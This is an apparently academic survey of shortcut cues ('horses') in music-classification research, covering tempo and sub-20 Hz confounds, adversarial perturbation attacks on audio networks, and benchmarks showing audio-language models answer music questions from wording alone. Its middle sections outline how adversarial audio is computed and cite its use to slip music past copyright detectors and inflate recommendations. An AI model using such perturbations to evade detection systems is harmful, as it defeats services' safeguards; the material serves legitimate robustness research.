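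Sturm's best answer is that DeSPerF gives little help to someone who wants to find or compose music with the rhythm of a Cha Cha. It is a horse for that purpose, and Sturm limited his verdict to the recognition of rhythmic patterns. DeSPerF is more useful for sorting recordings made for ballroom dancers. It got 92% of the labels right without being told the tempo, whereas a 2004 classifier that relied on a program's estimate of the tempo got 52% on a slightly harder set of labels. DeSPerF seems to have partly solved the real problem of choosing the right multiple of the beat.

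However, the relevance of tempo justifies only some of DeSPerF's behaviour. A Cha Cha sped up by 3.7 beats per minute is still a Cha Cha, not a Tango, and drumming with four beats to the bar is not a waltz at any tempo. Tempo can narrow the choice of dance, but a classifier needs other information where the dances' tempo ranges overlap. Dixon and colleagues' best classifier made 28 errors, 16 of which were confusions among Cha Cha, Tango and Rumba.

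Jensen and colleagues had already tried to take the tempo cue away from nearest-neighbour classifiers on BALLROOM. In one version of the test, they ignored any training song that had the same dance label as the test song and a tempo within 4% of it. They left out the Viennese Waltzes, whose tempi are all within 5% of one another. This is a harsh test for a system that relies on tempo, because the remaining training songs within 4% of the test song's tempo all have the wrong label.

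They compared several existing measures of rhythm with one they had designed to be insensitive to tempo. Their measure groups time lags into 60 bands, each longer than the one before by a fixed ratio, so playing a song faster only shifts its pattern by a few bands. It scored a few percentage points lower in the ordinary test but did significantly better than the others in the harsh one. A system trained on BALLROOM can therefore learn something about rhythm that still holds when the tempo changes, if its features make that easy to learn. Sturm suggested training DeSPerF on recordings stretched to many different tempi, or all brought to the same tempo, but he wondered whether it would then learn rhythm or find some other cue.

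### The Latin Music Database

The system that won in 2013 was trained on the Latin Music Database, not BALLROOM. Two professional dance teachers chose the Latin database's recordings according to how people dance to them. The database is about 4.5 times the size of BALLROOM, covers ten genres, and doesn't seem to have a strong link between tempo and label. If DeSPerF relied only on tempo, it should have done badly on this database.

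Sturm, Kereliuk and Larsen (2015), in *¿El Caballo Viejo?* (Spanish for "the old horse?"), rebuilt the winning system on the Latin recordings and repeated the stretching test. Tempo changes of at most 6% again greatly lowered or raised its performance. They concluded that the system was using some low-level characteristic of absolute time. A small change of speed removes a repetition every 0.48 seconds, for example, but preserves the rhythm, which depends on the relative timing of the notes.

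This result makes it harder to dismiss the BALLROOM findings as peculiar to ballroom dancing, but it explains less about what the system learned. In BALLROOM, Sturm could show that tempo varies with the label and that the system's mistakes followed tempo. In the Latin recordings, the stretching test shows that the system is sensitive to small changes of timing, but not which timings go with which genre, or why. The network may have learned a confound that nobody has noticed, or it may have learned relevant patterns in a way that fails when the speed changes.

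The collection has other faults that could have helped a classifier. Sturm (2015), in *Faults in the Latin Music Database and With its Use*, found that some of the replicated tracks differ slightly in playback speed. Most of the Tango tracks appear to date from between 1917 and 1935, and the recordings of Gaucha, a genre from southern Brazil, tend to cut off at around 14,000 Hz. A system that analyses the whole spectrum could recognise both genres by their sound quality. DeSPerF could not have used the Gaucha cutoff because its features stop at about 4,400 Hz. The replicas are too few to account for much of DeSPerF's score.

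MIREX's division of the tracks into three parts is also a problem. MIREX says it applies an artist filter, but 336 of the Tango tracks are by or about the singer Carlos Gardel, and no part contains more than 294 Tangos, so his recordings must be in both of the parts that contain Tangos. One part has no Gaucha or Sertaneja tracks and only one Bachata. On that part, MIREX gave one 2014 entry a normalised accuracy of 51.8%, counting the two missing genres as failures. Averaging over the eight genres present would have given 64.7%. If the system had mislabelled the one Bachata track, MIREX's figure would have been 41.8%.

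## Deep networks, small perturbations and inaudible frequencies

Sturm already suspected that tempo was the cue when he sped up and slowed down the ballroom recordings. In their 2015 study of deep networks, Kereliuk and colleagues used each network's parameters to calculate a small change to a recording that would mislead it, without starting from a suspected cue. They adapted the search that Szegedy and colleagues had used to make imperceptible changes to images. An input altered this way is called an adversarial example.

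Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such small, calculated changes can affect a network far more than random noise of the same size. Suppose a unit in a network multiplies each of 513 inputs by either +1 or −1 and adds up the results. Adding 0.02 to every input that is multiplied by +1, and subtracting 0.02 from all the others, raises the total by 513 × 0.02, or about 10. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically changing the total by less than 0.5.

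### Computing an adversarial example for sound

Kereliuk and colleagues built and attacked two types of network. Both take a spectrogram as input, which records how strong each frequency is at each moment. Their spectrograms have 513 frequencies for every 46-millisecond slice of sound, and each slice overlaps the next by half. The first type, a plain network with three hidden layers, labels one slice at a time. The second, a convolutional network, detects the same local patterns all over its input and takes 100 slices at a time, or about 2.35 seconds. In both types, the confidence in a label is its average probability over the whole recording.

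If f(x) is the label that a classifier gives to an input x, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change r that produces some other chosen label k:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = k.

Any change to a photograph's pixels gives another photograph, but the slices of a spectrogram can't be changed independently, because overlapping slices share half of their sound. If the search changed one slice and left its neighbours alone, there might be no sound with that spectrogram, and the network would have failed on something that nobody could play to it. Kereliuk and colleagues therefore added a step that keeps the spectrogram consistent with a real signal. They first choose a target label, and the search then goes as follows.

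1. Calculate how the network's confidence in the target label depends on each number in the spectrogram, and move every number slightly in the direction that raises the confidence.
2. Set any negative numbers to zero, since a frequency cannot have negative strength.
3. Combine the new strengths with the phases of the original recording (the position of each wave in its cycle), convert the result into sound, and compute the spectrogram of that sound.
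4. If the new spectrogram differs from the original by more than a fixed limit, scale the difference down to the limit.
5. Repeat from step 1 until the confidence reaches a set threshold, or for at most 100 rounds.

The limit in step 4 is a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). If X is the original spectrogram and X̂ the altered one, then

SNR = 20 log₁₀( ‖X‖ / ‖X̂ − X‖ ) decibels.

A higher figure means a smaller change. At 15 decibels, the usual limit in these experiments, the change has about 3% of the music's energy, and at 30 decibels it has 0.1%.

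### How far the accuracy fell

On the fault-filtered split of GTZAN, a system built on the plain network had a normalised accuracy of 0.49 before the attack. Kereliuk and colleagues picked a target label at random for each of the 290 test excerpts, so a completely successful attack would reduce the accuracy to chance, as this one did. The average SNR was 23 decibels, so the changes had about a two-hundredth of the energy of the music. The search for these changes used only the network, although a separate classifier made the final decision from the network's internal values.

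The convolutional network was harder to fool. On an artist-filtered split of the Latin Music Database, the same attack lowered its accuracy from 0.63 to 0.41. In their last experiment, the researchers removed the limit on the size of the change and aimed for a wrong answer every time. They also trained new versions of the networks on correctly labelled adversarial examples to try to make them more robust. The table gives the results on the Latin recordings.

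| Network | Accuracy before the attack | Accuracy after the attack | Average SNR (decibels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.63 | 0.03 | 37.8 |
| Plain, trained on adversarial examples | 0.55 | 0.06 | 36.5 |
| Convolutional | 0.63 | 0.21 | 9.6 |
| Convolutional, trained on adversarial examples | 0.56 | 0.21 | 9.7 |

The plain network failed almost completely after changes with about a six-thousandth of the music's energy. The changes that made the convolutional network fail were not small, with about a ninth of the music's energy, so its failures are much weaker evidence against it. Kereliuk and colleagues did not yet know why it was more robust.

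Training on adversarial examples made the networks slightly worse on ordinary recordings and barely helped against the attack. Kereliuk and colleagues suggested that training on a few adversarial examples does not protect a network from the rest because so many are possible. But the full search was too slow to use in training, so they made the training examples with a single step, which often confused the network but seldom produced a confident wrong answer. The experiment therefore does not show whether training on stronger examples would have worked.

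They also attacked ten recordings that Sturm had used in his paper on "horses", including the Rolling Stones' "Wild Horses" and Willie Nelson's "A Horse Called Music". They tried to make the GTZAN system give each song each of the ten genre labels, and succeeded in all but one case. The average SNR was 34.5 decibels when they required a confidence of 0.5, and 26.8 when they required 0.9. These changes were audible, unlike the invisible changes to photographs, but the researchers described the distortion as very minor and said that the pitches, rhythm, lyrics and instruments stayed the same. They based this on their own listening, but put the recordings online for others to judge.

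### Sensitivity without a named cue

These results show that the plain network's answers depend heavily on details that hardly matter to a listener, but not which details or why they would predict the labels. An adversarial example combines thousands of tiny adjustments, chosen only because together they raise the network's confidence in a wrong label. Slowing a recording by 5% without changing its pitch is much cruder, but if the answer changes, the system was probably using timing.

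Kereliuk and colleagues identified a possible cue when they suggested that high-frequency energy strongly influenced the networks. After their attack, the system labelled the finale of Mozart's Symphony No. 39 reggae, and the spectrum of the altered recording differed from the original mostly at high frequencies. Other adversarial examples seemed, on listening, to differ in the same way. To test the suggestion, they would have had to alter only the high frequencies, by the same amount in every recording, and measure the accuracy again.

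An adversarial example is also poor evidence of a confound. Goodfellow's explanation depends on the number of inputs, not on any fault in the data, so a network trained on a balanced collection might be just as easy to fool. Kereliuk and colleagues compared their networks to Clever Hans but acknowledged that they did not know whether the networks were using irrelevant characteristics of the Latin recordings.

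They had stronger evidence for questioning whether the networks had learned better features than the usual hand-designed ones. They trained a simple classifier on 13 numbers describing the shape of the spectrum and a count of how often the waveform crosses zero. It beat 15 of their 16 deep systems on the fault-filtered split of GTZAN. But it did much worse than the networks on the Latin recordings, so the networks had learned something there that the simple features didn't capture.

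Sturm and Flexer give the example of a genre classification system that used sound below the range of hearing as a cue. Researchers found this cue by examining the features one by one rather than by searching for a perturbation.

### Sound below 20 Hz

In 2016, Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues investigated why Andén and Mallat's scattering systems scored so well on GTZAN. They first worked out which part of the sound each feature describes. The one-layer version has 85 features, one per frequency band. Twelve of those bands are centred below 20 Hz, roughly the lowest frequency people can hear. Inaudible sound could therefore affect the system's classifications, although this analysis didn't show whether it did.

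The original classifier combined all the features in a way that made it hard to see what each one contributed. Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues replaced it with a decision tree, which tests single features in sequence, such as whether the energy in one band is above a certain level. They then trained a separate tree on each of the 85 features. Many of these trees did better than chance, and those trained on bands near or below 20 Hz were among the trees whose accuracy differed most between the random split and the fault-filtered one.

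Next they trained a tree on only the twelve features from below 20 Hz. On a random split, its normalised accuracy was 60.4%, almost the same as the 61% of Tzanetakis and Cook's original system. On the fault-filtered split it fell to 22.5%, still more than twice what guessing would give. The drop suggests that much of the information below 20 Hz identifies the artist or the recording.

These experiments showed that the inaudible sound could predict the labels. To test whether the original systems used it, the researchers left the systems as trained and filtered the test recordings, weakening sound below 20 Hz by at least 30 decibels, to a thousandth of its power or less. They heard no difference between the filtered recordings and the originals. The table shows normalised accuracy in per cent before and after filtering.

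| Features | Random split, before | Random split, after | Fault-filtered split, before | Fault-filtered split, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spectral features | 78.0 | 39.2 | 53.3 | 30.1 |
| Scattering, one layer | 79.2 | 31.6 | 55.0 | 22.4 |
| Scattering, two layers | 88.0 | 50.8 | 66.5 | 44.5 |
| Scattering, three layers | 83.6 | 64.8 | 68.3 | 53.2 |

Every system lost accuracy, and the one-layer system lost nearly 48 points on the random split. The systems with more layers lost less, perhaps because they had more information about how the sound changes over time.

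The inaudible sound is more than a cue to the artist's identity. The artist filter had raised the one-layer system's recall for classical music and lowered it for country, whereas removing the low frequencies did the opposite. The systems also still lost 13 to 33 points on the fault-filtered split, in which no artist appears in both the training and test sets.

This is among the clearest cases of a horse in the literature. Whether tempo matters to a dance is debatable, but it is very hard to argue that people recognise disco by sounds they cannot hear. However, the fall from 79% to 32% does not mean that 47 points of the original score came from inaudible sound. The features are logarithms of the energy in each band, so removing nearly all the energy below 20 Hz gives twelve of them extreme values that may never have occurred in training. Such values can cause errors even if the classifier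 made little use of those features before. Retraining the system on filtered recordings would show how well it could do without the cue.

The filter also had a gentle slope, so it must have weakened some audible bass just above 20 Hz. The researchers' own listening suggests that this made little difference to people, but it might have affected the systems. A later study used a much steeper filter.

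Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues suggested redesigning the bands to exclude frequencies below 20 Hz, or removing those frequencies from the recordings before training. Either change would be easy and could hardly harm a system meant to recognise what listeners hear.

### Measuring a confound within the experiment

An artist filter shows that a score depends on repeated artists, but it does not isolate the size of that effect. Applying it changes both the training set and the test set, so the two scores come from different systems tested on different excerpts. Some of the fall may be due to a harder test or less helpful training material. GTZAN also has only nine blues artists, which allows few different artist-filtered training and test splits.

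Rodríguez-Algarra, Sturm and Dixon (2019), in *Characterising Confounding Effects in Music Classification Experiments through Interventions*, proposed a way to test the same trained system with and without the confound. They called their sampling method the regulated bootstrap and applied it to each genre in GTZAN.

1. Draw 100 excerpts at random for training, putting each one back before drawing the next. Because of repeats, only about 63 of them are different.
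2. Use the excerpts that never came up as the test set.
3. Count the test excerpts by artists who do not appear in the training set. If there are at least ten, accept the division.
4. Otherwise, choose artists at random and set aside all their excerpts until there are at least ten. Draw a new training set from the rest, and check the count again.

In simulations, blues needed step 4 more than 99.9% of the time, and disco only about 0.1% of the time.

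The researchers then tested each system on the whole test set and on only the recordings by unfamiliar artists. They repeated both tests on copies of the recordings with the sound below 20 Hz removed, using a steep filter that left frequencies from 20 Hz upwards almost untouched. Since each system stayed the same across all four tests, any difference between its scores must come from the test material.

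The researchers trained 3,840 systems by combining 40 training sets, 12 sets of features and 8 learning methods. On average, normalised accuracy was 8.5 points lower for unfamiliar artists. The smaller test set does not fully explain this drop. Only 12.8% of the scores for unfamiliar artists were as high as the score on the whole test set, compared with about 54% of the scores on equally small test sets picked at random.

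The average hides a pattern, however. If y is a system's normalised accuracy on the whole test set and y′ its accuracy on unfamiliar artists, the line that best fits the results is

y′ = 0.712y + 0.034.

By this formula, a system that scores 0.60 on the whole test set would score about 0.46 on unfamiliar artists, while one that scores 0.30 would score about 0.25. Because the better system loses 14 points and the weaker one 5, subtracting a fixed number of points from every published score would not correct for repeated artists. The formula is less reliable for the highest scores, which deviated from the line. The effect also varied by genre. Recall fell by 19 points, or more than half, for blues, but by less than a tenth each for metal, classical and disco.

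Removing the sound below 20 Hz lowered accuracy by 9.8 points on average, but the loss depended heavily on the features used. Systems using scattering features lost between 41% and 57% of their accuracy, while those using other feature sets, including rhythm, harmony and common measures of timbre, lost at most 4%. Every system's recordings contained the cue, but it made a large difference only when the features retained it.

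Hip hop lost 5.5% of its recall after filtering, the least of any genre, while jazz lost 37%. If the filter had hurt the classifier by removing something musical, such as deep bass, hip hop should have suffered most. That explanation is therefore unlikely, though nobody has yet worked out which low-frequency sounds go with which genre.

Filtering also lowered accuracy by 28 points on the recordings used to train the systems. Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues took this as a sign that the systems often used the inaudible sound, or something related to it such as the overall energy, to recognise those recordings. One would also expect a drop if unfamiliar feature values simply caused errors. The researchers left the effects of confounds on training for later work, so this study does not separate the two explanations either.

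The results also bear on the claim that GTZAN's faults do not matter when comparing systems. The researchers ranked the methods under each condition and measured the agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The agreement between the ordinary ranking and the ranking for unfamiliar artists was 0.91, so about 95% of pairs of methods kept the same order. The reviewers who had defended comparisons on GTZAN were therefore mostly right about repeated artists, at least for these methods, despite Sturm's earlier counterexample. But removing sound below 20 Hz reduced the agreement to 0.52, which means about a quarter of the pairs changed order. With two-layer scattering features, naive Bayes, a simple method, went from nearly the worst to the best.

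Finally, the researchers tested whether the two confounds overlap. They compared the fall in accuracy when they made both changes at once with the sum of the falls from each change alone. For scattering features, the combined fall tended to be smaller than the sum. They concluded that the effects partly overlap, which is plausible because recordings by the same artist often share recording conditions.

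The comparison does not quite prove this, because the combined fall can be smaller than the sum of the separate falls even when the two effects are independent. Suppose a system scores 0.60, testing it on unfamiliar artists multiplies its score by 0.7, and filtering multiplies it by 0.5. The separate scores are 0.42 and 0.30, and the falls add up to 0.18 + 0.30 = 0.48. If the effects are independent, both changes together give 0.60 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.21, a fall of only 0.39. Since the researchers had found that the artist effect is roughly multiplicative, comparing ratios would have been a better test than comparing differences.

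They did not tune the learning methods, because they wanted a wide range of scores more than high ones. The best systems might therefore behave differently. The procedure also measures only known confounds.

### The exact pitch of the instruments

Qin and Lerch suspected that tuning might affect how a network classifies genre. Musicians usually tune to an A of 440 Hz, but the exact pitch varies, especially with acoustic instruments, and tuning slightly sharp doesn't change which genre listeners hear. They adapted a network that other researchers had trained to tag music, and tested it on GTZAN and on FMA-small, a dataset of 8,000 clips in eight genres. They shifted the pitch of the test recordings by up to five semitones in either direction, in steps of about a fifth of a semitone, without changing the tempo.

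Accuracy was highest for the unaltered recordings, at 88.0% on GTZAN and 61.9% on FMA-small. It generally fell as the pitch shift grew, but peaked at or near each whole semitone and dipped in between. Shifting a song in standard tuning by one semitone moves its notes onto other standard pitches, whereas a half-semitone shift puts every note between two of them, and the network was evidently sensitive to the difference.

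This wave-like pattern is more convincing than a simple fall in accuracy would be, because damage from the pitch-shifting software should get worse as the shift grows and would probably not ease off at every whole semitone. Qin and Lerch also examined the software's code and talked to its developers to make sure that it did not favour particular shifts.

The pattern was strong for pop and weak for jazz. Qin and Lerch suggested that electronic instruments nearly always use 440 Hz by default, so the training examples vary little in tuning for genres that depend on these instruments. This fits the results but allows two explanations. The network may have learned that standard tuning is a sign of pop, which would make tuning a confound, or it may handle unfamiliar pitches badly in any genre. One could test this by checking whether the network tends to label mistuned pop songs as genres with more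 varied tuning.

When Qin and Lerch also trained the network on pitch-shifted recordings, the wave disappeared, and accuracy stayed roughly constant except for a slight decline at large shifts. This supports the idea that training on altered copies can remove a known cue, but the alteration has to match the cue. Researchers who add pitch-shifted copies to their training data usually shift them by whole semitones, which leaves the tuning the same, so it might not solve the problem.

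### Later attacks on music systems

Much of the later adversarial work on music treats altered recordings as a security threat. *SirenAttack* (2019) tested its method on two neural networks trained on GTZAN, including when the attacker does not know a network's training data. It warned that a competitor could use such recordings to spoil a music service's recommendations.

Copyright detection systems, which compare uploaded music with a database of protected recordings, are a more obvious target. *Adversarial Attacks on Copyright Detection Systems* (2019) points out that they are especially exposed because people upload files directly. An altered music file reaches the detector exactly as the attacker made it, whereas an altered road sign has to fool a camera from many angles and in different light. According to *MAIA* (2025), a paper on music attacks, earlier work had shown that small perturbations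 could get music past systems such as YouTube's Content ID.

A copyright detector that fails in this way has a security problem, even if everything it measures is relevant. It is not a horse, because it is meant to use the peculiarities of a particular recording, as Shazam does.

Prinz and Flexer (2020), in *End-to-End Adversarial White Box Attacks on Music Instrument Classification*, changed the waveform directly, so the result was always a real sound. This avoided the spectrogram difficulty that Kereliuk and colleagues had faced. With almost imperceptible changes, their "white box" attacks, which use full knowledge of the network, brought its accuracy close to chance and could make it output any instrument label they wanted. Prinz, Flexer and Widmer (2021) later attacked a real music recommender and artificially raised how often songs were played.

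A recommender that suggests songs similar to the last one tends to have hubs, which are songs that come up as similar to many others. An attacker can profit by turning a song into a hub, so the practical stakes are clearer here than in genre recognition. *Defending a Music Recommender Against Hubness-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) addresses this problem and cites Sturm's paper on "horses".

Adversarial examples can also test tools for explaining a classifier's answers. One such tool, LIME, estimates which parts of an input mattered most to an answer. *On the veracity of local model agnostic explanations* (2021) tested LIME on adversarial examples built so that the parts of the sound potentially responsible for the wrong answer were known. LIME did not necessarily find those parts. A researcher who uses LIME to identify a suspicious cue therefore still needs to change that cue and see whether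 the answer changes.

*Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations* (Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues, 2026) combines a calculated attack with the kind of change that Sturm used. The search can only make each frequency band louder or quieter by a constant amount throughout the recording. For one of the two networks, this leaves 128 numbers to adjust instead of every number in the spectrogram. The result is a filter, which resembles the effect of a different microphone or room more closely than added noise does. If the network's answer changes, the experimenter at least knows that altering the balance of frequencies was enough to change it.

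They attacked networks trained to recognise everyday sounds, spoken commands and musical instruments. The instrument dataset had about 306,000 recorded notes. Even fairly mild filters sharply reduced accuracy on all three tasks. The calculated filters did significantly more damage than randomly chosen ones in five of the six combinations of network and dataset. In the sixth, which used one of the instrument networks, their advantage was not significant. Random searches like those of Gouyon and colleagues may therefore often miss the most harmful filters.

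Training on the calculated filters made the networks much more robust but slightly less accurate on unaltered sound. On the larger datasets, this training took up to ten times as long. Kereliuk and colleagues had found almost no benefit from adversarial training, but their attack could change far more numbers, and they had trained on weaker examples than they tested with.

Dettmer and colleagues judged the milder filters not easy to notice but left a listening test for future work. Such a test would matter most for the strongest filters, which could in principle silence a recording.

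## Music question answering without the audio, and detectors of AI-made music

Dettmer and colleagues searched for filters that mislead a network. In *I Guess That's Why They Call it the Blues* (2026), Kelly and Chockler of King's College London searched instead for the parts of a recording that are enough to produce its label. They used Sturm's comparison with Clever Hans, but pointed out that blocking a signal shows only that the horse can no longer use it properly, not which part the horse was using.

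### Frequencies that are enough for a genre

Kelly and Chockler's program, FreqReX, splits a half-minute excerpt into about 240,000 frequencies. It removes different groups of them, records the label the network gives to the rest, and uses the results to rank the frequencies by importance. It then starts with no frequencies and adds them in order of importance until the original label returns and stays. They call the result a sufficient set, and a sufficient set is also necessary if removing it from the full recording changes the label.

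The researchers applied FreqReX to five publicly available networks that others had adapted to classify GTZAN. The table shows the average percentage of frequencies that was sufficient for some of the genres.

| Network | Classical | Blues | Hip hop | Disco | Rock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AST | 0.37 | 3.68 | 4.67 | 7.93 | 21.90 |
| Wav2Vec2 | 0.11 | 6.27 | 1.85 | 11.26 | 27.19 |
| DistilHuBERT, first version | 0.44 | 1.22 | 0.30 | 17.78 | 40.39 |
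| DistilHuBERT, second version | 2.22 | 2.03 | 0.11 | 21.45 | 27.25 |
| Whisper | 0.20 | 0.26 | 1.14 | 41.23 | 10.51 |

When the researchers mixed the reduced versions of 99 classical excerpts together, three of the networks still classified the result as "classical", although it did not sound like any genre. The researchers concluded that none of the networks appeared to use relevant musical knowledge.

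The small percentages are weaker evidence for this than they seem. A network has to give every sound one of ten labels, however strange the sound. If it labels most thin, unfamiliar sounds "classical", almost any small set of frequencies will be sufficient for "classical". The results fit this explanation. When Kelly and Chockler removed the necessary set from each recording, Whisper and Wav2Vec2 labelled most of the remainders "classical", and the first DistilHuBERT network labelled 409 of them "hip hop". In each case, this was the genre for which the network needed the fewest frequencies.

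Removing only a few frequencies is a better test, because the result still sounds like music. In *Validating Few-shot Bird Vocalisation Detection through Causal Explanations*, García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues (2025) give an example in which this changed a network's answer from "blues" to "classical", although the excerpt still sounded like blues.

Kelly and Chockler also tried changing the strength of individual frequencies. According to their abstract, changing one frequency altered the label 58% of the time. Their detailed results suggest that this figure covers only successful attacks on the most fragile genre network. Since 79% of attacks on that network succeeded, changing one frequency would have altered the label for about 46% of all its recordings. The same calculation gives about 9% for AST, the most resistant network. A change to one frequency is not necessarily small, because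 a loud whistle lasting half a minute is close to a single frequency. However, the researchers looked for the smallest change that worked, and many of the changes were so slight that they disappeared when saved as an ordinary sound file.

### Multiple-choice questions about music

If a model also reads text, an experimenter can go further and remove the recording. An audio-language model takes a recording and a written question, such as "Which instrument plays the melody?", and answers in words. Developers usually build one by connecting an audio encoder to a language model that has already learned a lot about music from text.

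Written answers are hard to score. *MusicQA*, an early dataset, provides reference answers, and researchers measured how closely a model's wording matched them. *Assessing Factual Music Comprehension in Large Audio Language Models* (2025) used unrelated recordings as a baseline and concluded that such comparisons had "no discriminative power". Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the score is the percentage of correct choices.

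*MuChoMusic* (Weck, Manco and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,187 such questions about 644 tracks. A language model wrote them from people's descriptions of the music, and 222 paid participants recruited online checked them against the recordings. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%. Of the three wrong options, one is relevant to the question but false of the track, one is true of the track but doesn't answer the question, and one is both false and irrelevant.

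With this design, someone who has not heard the track can often rule out the two irrelevant options, and guessing between the other two would then score 50%. The best of the five models that Weck and colleagues tested, Qwen-Audio, scored 51.4%. The worst, MusiLingo, scored 21.1%, partly because it failed to choose any option on more than a quarter of the questions.

They then replaced each recording with white noise or a randomly chosen track. Qwen-Audio and SALMONN did significantly worse, but the other three models, all designed specifically for music, did not. One of those three, M2UGen, had scored 42.9% in the main test, slightly more than SALMONN's 41.8%, so the benchmark score did not distinguish a model that used the recording from one that apparently did not.

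Zang, O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Are you really listening?*, gave the same questions to 11 language models that cannot process sound. The models often refused to answer until the researchers told them to guess. Eight then scored over 50%, and the best reached 56.4%. Llama 3 8B outscored OpenMU, an audio-language model built from it, though this comparison is loose because OpenMU's score came from its developers' own tests.

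The language models' written reasoning shows how they answered without the audio. One question was which instrument begins a piece, and the options were a synthesizer, a "rueful tune", an acoustic guitar and vocals. Llama 3.1 70B ruled out the tune because it is not an instrument, then chose the guitar, the correct answer, because many folk, rock and pop songs begin with one.

Some researchers still report scores on the original questions. *TinyMU* (2026) describes a small model as having a "strong capacity for music understanding and reasoning". The model scored 58.6%, only about two points more than a language model had scored without any music. The larger MiDashengLM scored about 71%, which is stronger evidence that it used the recordings.

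### Rebuilding the wrong answers

Zang and colleagues kept the questions and correct answers but replaced the wrong options. To measure how much a question depends on the music, they defined a perceptual index,

PI = P(wrong options) / P(all options),

where P is the probability that a text-only model assigns to the options. A model with no preference among four options gives a PI of 0.75. The average for *MuChoMusic* was 0.427, which means that the text-only model assigned the correct answer an average probability of 0.573 without hearing anything.

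The researchers used one language model to generate many plausible wrong answers to each question, and another, Qwen 2.5 7B, to select the most tempting ones. Qwen compared the correct answer with three wrong ones at a time, and the wrong answer to which it gave the highest probability was kept, until four remained for each question. The researchers then asked each question four times, leaving out a different wrong answer each time.

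The average PI rose to 0.861, and the text-only models fell to around chance. The audio-language models also scored lower, but still above chance. With noise in place of the music, they fell to chance or below, so their remaining success depended on the recordings.

This procedure resembles deflation, except that the researchers searched for misleading answers instead of misleading filters. It has the same drawback: a low score exaggerates how little a model knows, because the new questions penalise sensible guesses. The average probability of the correct answer is 0.139, well below the 0.25 of a neutral test. The new questions are still a clear improvement for their intended purpose of showing whether the recording helps.

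Replacing the wrong answers could not fix faults in the questions. Two have the official answer "Not specified in the description", and 17 mention where the music was recorded, which nobody could reliably tell by listening. Another language model flagged 16.9% of the question-and-answer pairs as faulty, but it made mistakes too. The new wrong answers also came from written descriptions, so some may be true of the music.

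### Questions written by musicians

Weck, Puentes and colleagues (2026), in *HumMusQA*, had three music theory experts write 320 questions and answer one another's without seeing the solutions. They revised the questions until nobody had further objections. The table shows the percentage of correct answers; random guessing would again score 25%.

| Model | With the music | With noise | With silence |
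|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 64.3 | 46.2 | 47.0 |
| Music Flamingo | 58.5 | 42.9 | 42.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.9 | 37.8 | 39.8 |

Experts wrote the questions carefully, but some could evidently still be answered from their wording alone. For example, one question asked for the name of "a very popular type of synthesizer sound". The answer was "supersaw", and the alternatives were the plain square, triangle and sine waves.

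The recordings did raise scores, by 16 to 18 points. Noise might itself lower a model's score, but silence gave much the same result, and Gemini scored 42.7% with only the text. The music made almost no difference on the 17% of questions that the researchers had classed as hardest, where Gemini got 50.5% right with it and 50.0% without it. Those questions were supposed to require formal musical training, but they tested how well this model could guess from the wording.

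*Music Flamingo* (2025) states that its model shows how models can move towards "layered, human-like perception of songs". The model scored 43% on *HumMusQA* without hearing any songs, so most of its score with audio isn't evidence of perception.

However, the share of its score that a model keeps without audio can be misleading. Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, found that eight models kept 60 to 72% of their scores without audio on three benchmarks of speech and other sound. On a four-choice test, where chance is 25%, a model that scored 40% with audio would keep 62.5% of its score by guessing. Researchers need to report the chance score alongside the scores with and without audio.

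Comparing a model's answers to individual questions with and without the audio also helps. *Don't CLAP* (2026) asked Qwen2-Audio to choose between two captions for a piece of music. It chose correctly 64.4% of the time from the captions alone and 68.1% with the audio. On questions about which instrument started first, its choice with the audio was right in 92% of cases where its text-only choice had been right, but in only 38% where that choice had been wrong, so the music mostly left its choices unchanged. On timbre, its choices with the audio had little to do with its text-only choices, but were right slightly less often.

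### The newest models

In *PianoBench*, Bradshaw, Bukey and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on 250 questions about short piano passages. They drew the questions from teaching videos and chose wrong answers that a model tended to pick when it had no access to the music. A team member checked everything by ear. The table gives the percentage correct for some of the models that answered under three conditions: with no music, with the recording, and with a text listing the pitch, loudness, start and duration of every note.

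| Model | No music | Recording | Notes as text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.6 | 80.4 | 89.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.0 | 64.0 | 88.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 Omni Plus | 52.0 | 63.2 | 57.2 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 48.8 | 55.6 | 86.8 |
| Inkling | 47.2 | 46.8 | 66.4 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 44.8 | 45.2 | 58.4 |

This experiment has an advantage over the earlier ones because the notes help show whether a model that gains nothing from a recording lacks the musical knowledge to answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash gained 27 points from the notes but only two points (five questions) from the recording, so it had the knowledge to work out answers but got very little from the sound. None of the models with freely downloadable weights gained more than six points from audio.

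Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better, scoring 17 points higher with the recording than without it. The researchers also tried an irrelevant transformation of the kind Sturm wanted, playing the same notes on a virtual piano. The model scored 78.4% on this version, so its success does not depend much on the sound of a particular instrument or room.

A model that answers from the wording of the questions alone is a horse if its developers present its score as evidence that it listens to the music. The resemblance to Clever Hans is closer here than in genre recognition, because the person who writes the question unintentionally gives away the answer, as Hans's questioners did. Knowing that folk songs often begin with a guitar is musical knowledge, but it is not evidence of how a particular song begins. Gemini 3.1 Pro only partly fits this definition, because the wording accounts for much of its score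 but the recording clearly contributes.

However, removing the audio cannot expose every horse. A model might detect the crackle of an old record, infer that the music dates from the 1930s, and choose "clarinet" over "synthesizer". Its score would fall without the recording, even though it had not recognised a clarinet. To find such cues, researchers have to change the sound, as Won and colleagues did for taggers.

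### Detecting music made by AI

According to CNA's *Deezer launches free AI music detector for users of major streaming platforms*, the French streaming service Deezer was receiving nearly 75,000 AI-generated tracks a day in June 2026, over 44% of its new music. Deezer labels these tracks and leaves them out of its recommendations, so a musician whose work is wrongly labeled could lose listeners.

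A detector of AI-made music can easily be a horse. In *Detecting AI-Generated Piano Music with a Spectrogram CNN*, Bordovský trained a network on 39 AI-generated piano tracks and 42 human recordings. It reached near-perfect accuracy, but he then noticed a systematic difference in loudness between the two sets and suspected that factors unrelated to the music had influenced the result. A detector that relies on loudness would fail if someone changed the volume.

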